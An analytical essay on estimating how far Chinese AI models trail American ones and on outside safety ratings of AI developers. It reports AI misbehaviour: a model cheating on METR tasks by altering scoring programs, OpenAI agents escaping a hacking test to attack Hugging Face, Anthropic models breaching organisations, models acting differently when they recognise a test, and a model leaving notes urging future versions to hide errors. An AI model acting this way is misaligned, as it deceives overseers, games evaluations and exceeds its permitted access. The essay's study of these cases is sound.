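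Even an exact count of chips would be a poor guide to what Chinese developers can build. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, a tiny fraction of China's supply. When it later tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch they couldn't complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Testing a developer's models is a better way to find out what it has achieved.

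### How a test score becomes a lag in months

In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Pro as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, ran it on cloud servers and published the results on 1 May. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the best American models.

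To combine scores from different benchmarks, the testers adapted item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. Under the formula, each additional 200 points on the published scale triples a model's odds of solving any given task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with a 50 percent chance has odds of 1 to 1. A model 200 points higher has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75 percent chance, and one 400 points higher has odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance.

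| Model | Score | Chance on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 1,260 | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 999 | 75% |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 800 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 749 | 43% |

The testers converted the gap in points into months by plotting the best American and Chinese models by release date, fitting a trend line to each group and measuring how many months one line trailed the other. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

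The margin of error on V4 Pro's score is 28 points. The American frontier had risen by about 460 points in under nine months, or more than 50 points a month, so 28 points amount to about two weeks of progress. The estimate is less certain than this suggests, because the margin covers only statistical noise and not the choice of tests.

That choice matters because the method assumes each model has a single level of ability, which doesn't describe V4 Pro well. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but scored 46 percent to Opus's 63 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and 32 percent to Opus's 46 on a set of hacking challenges. CAISI gave equal weight to mathematics, natural science, software engineering, abstract reasoning and hacking. A government worried mainly about cyberattacks could reasonably give hacking more weight, and would find a longer lag.

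### Two months or eight

Other estimates of how far such models trail the frontier are shorter.

| Estimator | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 2 months | V4 Pro on benchmarks DeepSeek chose |
| Epoch AI | About 4 months | Open models in general |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4–7 months | Cyber tasks |
| CAISI | About 8 months | V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields |

DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, though DeepSeek didn't publish an estimate of the lag itself. The American testers at CAISI reran one of the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got the same result, so there is no sign that DeepSeek invented its scores. But DeepSeek reported the benchmarks on which its model did well, while CAISI's testers chose theirs before they saw any results, which is a much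 better method.

The estimates also differ in what they cover. Epoch's four-month lag is for open models, some of which are American, including one from OpenAI. V4 Pro is also open, so the best open model must do at least as well as V4 Pro on any given set of tests. The lag for open models can therefore be shorter than DeepSeek's without the estimates conflicting. The British figure covers only one field.

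The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured. Suppose an American developer releases a model in January and a better one in July, and a Chinese developer matches the January model in June. The Chinese model is five months behind at release. If Chinese developers release nothing new, the lag grows to nine months by October, although neither country's engineers have become slower. An average over several years smooths out these jumps, but it can hide a recent change. The eight-month estimate describes the spring of 2026, and developers in both countries have released newer models since.

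Developers can also get different scores from the same model, because each tester decides how much text the model may produce and which tools it can use. This is probably why CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, tend to be lower than other testers'. Comparisons between models are still valid if the limits lower every model's score equally, but a strict text limit will have a larger effect on a model that needs more text to reach the same answer.

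### Secret questions

Two of the nine benchmarks had questions that developers could not simply look up. Independent researchers hold the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and CAISI built PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

Outsiders can't check unpublished tests, which may contain wrong answers or faulty scoring. The tester here also belongs to a government that wants to show an American lead. When the 2025 evaluation came out, Lutnick, whose department also controls chip exports, announced that it was "clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". None of this shows that the testers were biased, but an intelligence agency in their position would also be suspected of bias.

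The case for secrecy is that published questions end up in models' training data. A model can then do well by remembering the answers, and developers can tune it for the kinds of questions they know are coming. The results fit this explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent and V4 Pro 74, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.5 times as high. On PortBench, they scored 78 and 44 percent, so its odds were about 4.5 times as high. (The PortBench figure is rough because the benchmark gives partial credit.) If both benchmarks measure programming skill, V4 Pro's public score probably overstated its skill.

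The tests may measure different skills, however. Moving a whole program to another language takes longer than fixing one bug, and V4 Pro may be worse at long jobs. It also did badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI drew from a university's online platform, so secrecy can't explain the whole gap. A cleaner test would compare its scores on new, unpublished questions with its scores on old public ones of exactly the same kind.

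On balance, eight months is a better estimate than two, because DeepSeek picked its own tests, while CAISI committed to its list in advance. Much of the disagreement would be resolved if an organisation with no stake in the result held the questions and published each set after retiring it. The model is open, so anyone who doubts CAISI's result can already rerun the public tests.

### When the model cheats

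Direct testing can also be misleading when a model finds a way to pass without doing the task. METR, an American nonprofit, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a horizon of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

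One set of results can give very different estimates of a model's horizon, depending on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks. It solves six without cheating, fails six and cheats on eight, perhaps by altering the program that marks its work. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 30 percent. If the tester discards those eight runs, it is six out of twelve, or 50 percent. If the tester counts them as successes, it is 70 percent. Now suppose the success rate falls by ten percentage points each time the tasks double in length. The 40-point difference then equals four doublings, so the longest estimate of the horizon is 16 times the shortest.

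None of these scoring rules is right for every purpose. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. Measuring what the model could do is harder, because a run in which it cheated doesn't show whether it could have finished the task properly. Discarding those runs overstates the model's ability if it cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it. METR had also said in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks, so the two higher figures mainly show that the model had exceeded the range those tasks could measure.

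Testers could see GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, but a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour in response would be harder to catch.

### Models that nobody outside can test

Outsiders can usually test a model only after its developer releases it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months, anyone who judged the company by its public models was judging an older generation. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. Outsiders could check the proofs the company chose to publish, but they could not run the model on their own problems.

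Unreleased models make every lag estimate uncertain. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one released eight months earlier. If the American developer kept its model private for five months before release and the Chinese developer for one, the real gap between the two laboratories is 8 + 5 − 1 = 12 months. If the Chinese developer kept its model private longer than the American one did, the gap is less than eight months. Published tests don't measure these delays, so CAISI's lag estimate compares only released models. A government that wants to know what a laboratory can do today has to estimate the delays separately.

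Industrial evidence can help outsiders estimate what an AI developer can do. Chip purchases and data centre construction limit how much computing power the developer could have used. But the limit is loose, and DeepSeek's results with 2,048 chips are a reason not to infer too much about capabilities from it. Former employees and outside testers with early access may know more, though they often sign non-disclosure agreements.

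### Where the comparison with states works

Estimating Huawei's production is much like estimating a rival state's arms production. Analysts work from plans, purchases, leaks and dismantled equipment, and they argue about unit counts, stockpiles and bottlenecks. The companies control the best figures and have reasons to slant them. A company raising money wants to look strong, while one that depends on smuggled parts may prefer to look weak.

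The comparison fails for released models because outsiders can test them directly. A tester can get a copy of V4 Pro and run it on a task a thousand times, and a sceptic in another country can repeat the test. Cold War analysts had no way to do this with a Soviet tank division. Engineers who examined a captured tank learned nothing about its crew, whereas a test of a model measures its actual performance on the task. This removes much of the guesswork that ruined the forecasts for Kyiv and Kabul.

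No benchmark measures the skill of a developer's staff, their unpublished ideas or how quickly they can turn new chips into a better model. These are closer to training and command in an army. CAISI could test V4 Pro within weeks of its release, but to forecast DeepSeek's next model its analysts would have to judge the people building it.

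## Outside estimates of how safe AI developers are

A developer's safety depends on its staff as much as on its models. Engineers have to notice when a test environment is connected to the internet, and managers have to delay a profitable release when a test goes badly. These habits are as hard to measure as an army's will to fight. In 2026 AI programs broke into real organisations during tests, so outsiders can now compare some earlier safety ratings with what happened.

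### What outsiders can see

Developers control most of the evidence about their own safety.

| Evidence | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | The developer | Managers can rewrite them |
| System cards, the reports developers publish on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards | The developer | The developer chooses the tests and writes up the results |
| Outside tests before release | The developer, which grants access | Access may be short or narrow |
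| Outside tests after release | The testers | They come too late for dangers that arise during development |
| Staff accounts | Employees, within their confidentiality agreements | Few people speak, and some have a grievance |
| Incident reports | The developer, the victim or a court | Nobody reports what nobody noticed |

Policies are weak evidence of what a company will do under pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

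### How the safety ratings are made

The Axios story drew on the best-known public rating, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

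| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | D |
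| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | D- |

Only some of these grades reflect what companies do in practice. For risk assessment, the experts judged tests that companies had carried out, and for current harms they looked at benchmark results, past incidents and military work. The grade for safety frameworks is based on published documents. For information sharing, companies could earn credit by signing international pledges, answering the institute's own survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. The grades for existential safety and governance cover both promises and practice.

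This affects the ranking. Meta came fourth overall, partly because of a fuller safety framework and better disclosure, but it scored below two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, on current harms. Even the evidence of what companies do in practice comes largely from the companies themselves, and the institute concedes that it has to assume their official reports are truthful.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Several of the seven, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, are well known for warning about extreme risks from AI. Averaging doesn't remove a shared leaning, which may make all the grades harsher without changing the developers' ranking much.

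Mistral, a French developer, objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection has some merit, because Mistral publishes open models, and a developer can't monitor a copy running on someone else's computer. But Z.ai also publishes open models and scored higher, and a company with open models can still publish a safety framework or answer a survey. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey.

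Another rating measures only disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they reveal about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and use. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) presents this as a significant decline, but some of the fall reflects new indicators and the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

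The scoring began with a report on each company's main model. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies wrote their own reports and the researchers wrote the other six, including Anthropic's. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

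Transparency is a poor measure of safety. IBM scored 95 for transparency, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. That is a reason to distrust them, but it doesn't show what they do in private. Business customers seem to have some influence on what companies disclose. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell only to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they build their models.

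### The incidents of 2026

The institute published its index on 7 July 2026. Four days later, agents from OpenAI began breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were supposed to be taking a hacking test in isolation. METR, the nonprofit that measures models' time horizons, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that they had mainly been trying to work out how the test was scored.

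OpenAI had given some warning of the ability involved. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February, it treated the model as highly capable at hacking, as a precaution. But outsiders can't tell from a rating of hacking ability whether a test environment will contain a model, or whether staff will notice in time if it doesn't.

The index had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, with praise for its broad range of tests and use of outside testers, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind got the same letter grade. The institute's written advice would have prepared readers better than the grades did. It urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models inside the company before broad internal use began. The intrusion happened during internal testing, so it was the kind of risk this advice addressed. METR's June report of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol was also a warning.

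Anthropic, which had the best overall grade, also had failures. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that three Anthropic models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. The index had praised Anthropic's tests for scheming, and in March METR (2026) had reviewed an unredacted risk report on an earlier Anthropic model and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly. Such a report mostly covers the model, but these breaches also happened because a person set up a test badly.

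Outsiders learned of the Hugging Face attack much sooner than they learned of Anthropic's breaches. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Anthropic disclosed its breaches on 30 July, at least three months after the first one. Victims have good reason to speak quickly, but they can report only the intrusions they notice. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of further admissions after the Hugging Face attack, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website.

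In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". This is an accusation, and the count depends on what the state's lawyers call an incident. But even if only a quarter of the 80 were serious, the public record in July covered a small part of what had happened. A court can force a company to hand over internal messages, which nobody compiling a rating can do.

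The two top-ranked companies had the two best-known sets of incidents that summer, so a high rank was no assurance against a serious failure. This doesn't mean that higher-ranked companies are less safe, because these two also run some of the most capable agents and may look harder for problems. The incidents also don't prove that the ratings were wrong. A C+ is not a probability, so no single accident can contradict it, and nobody can calculate a Brier score for the index.

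### Why openness can look like danger

Suppose one developer has 10 incidents in a year, notices eight and publishes all eight. Another has 30, notices six and publishes three. Anyone counting public reports will conclude that the first developer is nearly three times as dangerous, though it had a third as many incidents. If the first then improves its monitoring and finds and publishes all 10, its record will appear to get worse.

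This bias can affect the safety index in both directions. One indicator covers publicly reported incidents and the company's response, so a developer that discloses an incident gives graders more reason to mark it down. The same disclosure can earn credit under information sharing. A company that stays silent avoids the penalty but loses points on many other indicators, and the institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Its F for xAI is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't verify the company's safety than that xAI's models are more dangerous than Anthropic's.

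How each incident was discovered would be more informative. If a developer's monitors catch an agent within minutes, that shows part of its safety system works, but if the developer first hears about the incident from the victim, that part failed. How long the developer took to disclose the incident is also useful, as long as outsiders know when it found out.

Legally requiring every developer to report the same things could reduce the bias. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days. But its definition of these incidents is narrow, and the public will see only anonymised summaries. The state may therefore learn about an incident long before an outside rater can count it.

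### When a model recognises the test

Companies have less control over tests of their models than over the other evidence, but these tests work only if a model behaves as it would in ordinary use. In September 2025, Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published an experiment conducted with OpenAI that shows this difficulty. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking an instruction. Across varied tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

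However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if it described the situation as a test and more if it described the situation as real. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests rather than from better conduct.

The size of this bias depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks but in only 0.5 percent of tasks it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 80 percent of tests. Testers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.4 percent, about a quarter of the true rate. If a newer version recognises 95 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to about 1 percent. The model looks more than twice as safe, although its behaviour in real use is the same. Running more tests of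 the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 10 percent.

Later findings have made the problem look worse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes further joint work with OpenAI on how awareness of oversight affects models' behaviour. As reward-based training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to reward over what users or OpenAI's leaders had asked for. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports another OpenAI finding, that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A customer testing the finished model can't search the training records for such notes, as the developer can.

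Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers could not have caught the Hugging Face problem under the usual arrangement, because they often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release. The problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was offering to do the closer work it recommended, but the timing supports its argument. A model is also less likely to mistake the ordinary use recorded inside a company for a test.

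### Assessors inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. By mid-October METR had a team at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team's six members received offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

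Other evaluators face tighter limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

An earlier METR review shows that outside reviewers can learn more than a developer tells the public. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version, which METR read and which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true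 factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but differs in finding it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody outside the company could have reached that judgement by testing the released models.

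Readers still can't check the assessment for themselves. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a "roadmap". That concern is reasonable, and the redactions also protect a trade secret.

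The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR takes no payment for this work, but developers give it access and free use of their models, and they could stop inviting it. Its record is reassuring. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR access again afterward.

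OpenAI's programme is narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced on 16 November that it had chosen four assessors.

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of training that uses rewards, and plans a separate test of its monitoring.
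- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Altman had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and that they can ask to speak to more people.

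Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes, it seems correctly, that the programme falls short of the pledge. He also quotes a condition that matters more than the missing chat messages, which is that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but the need for confirmation or independent proof still makes staff accounts the hardest evidence to publish. These accounts are also some of the best evidence on whether managers listen to warnings, which training logs don't record.

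The METR reports of 5 November came from an arrangement that began before the September pledges, and OpenAI announced its pilots eleven days later. Most of what Amodei and Altman promised was therefore still to come at the end of November. Both companies also choose their own assessors, so a developer that has a lot to hide can choose not to invite any.

### Legal powers and international inspection

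Governments can make disclosure mandatory. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models itself. It can fine a company that refuses or gives false information up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. These powers cover companies that ignore voluntary surveys, but officials have to know what to ask for, and the documents won't include warnings that nobody wrote down.

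Illinois plans to require outside audits of AI developers from 2028. Their value will depend on the standard the auditors use. If they check mainly whether a company follows its own policy, a company with a vague policy will pass more easily than one with a strict policy. The Future of Life Institute found that even the leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, so an auditor might have little to measure. Two years is also a long wait when models fall behind the best within a few months.

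An agreement between rival countries would need stronger checks, because each government would suspect the other of cheating. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. According to the institute, neither company has defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

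*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a method for verifying training runs. Specialised chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would then sample chips and repeat parts of the calculation to check whether the snapshots matched the record. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a banned run. If each chip keeps its snapshots, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one that took part.

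That calculation leaves out unregistered chips, and the disputes over Huawei's output and smuggled memory suggest that a complete register would be hard to compile. The method would also verify only how developers had used their chips. Inspectors could confirm that a company had stayed below an agreed limit on training, but they would still need to ask its staff whether anyone had investigated the last alarm.
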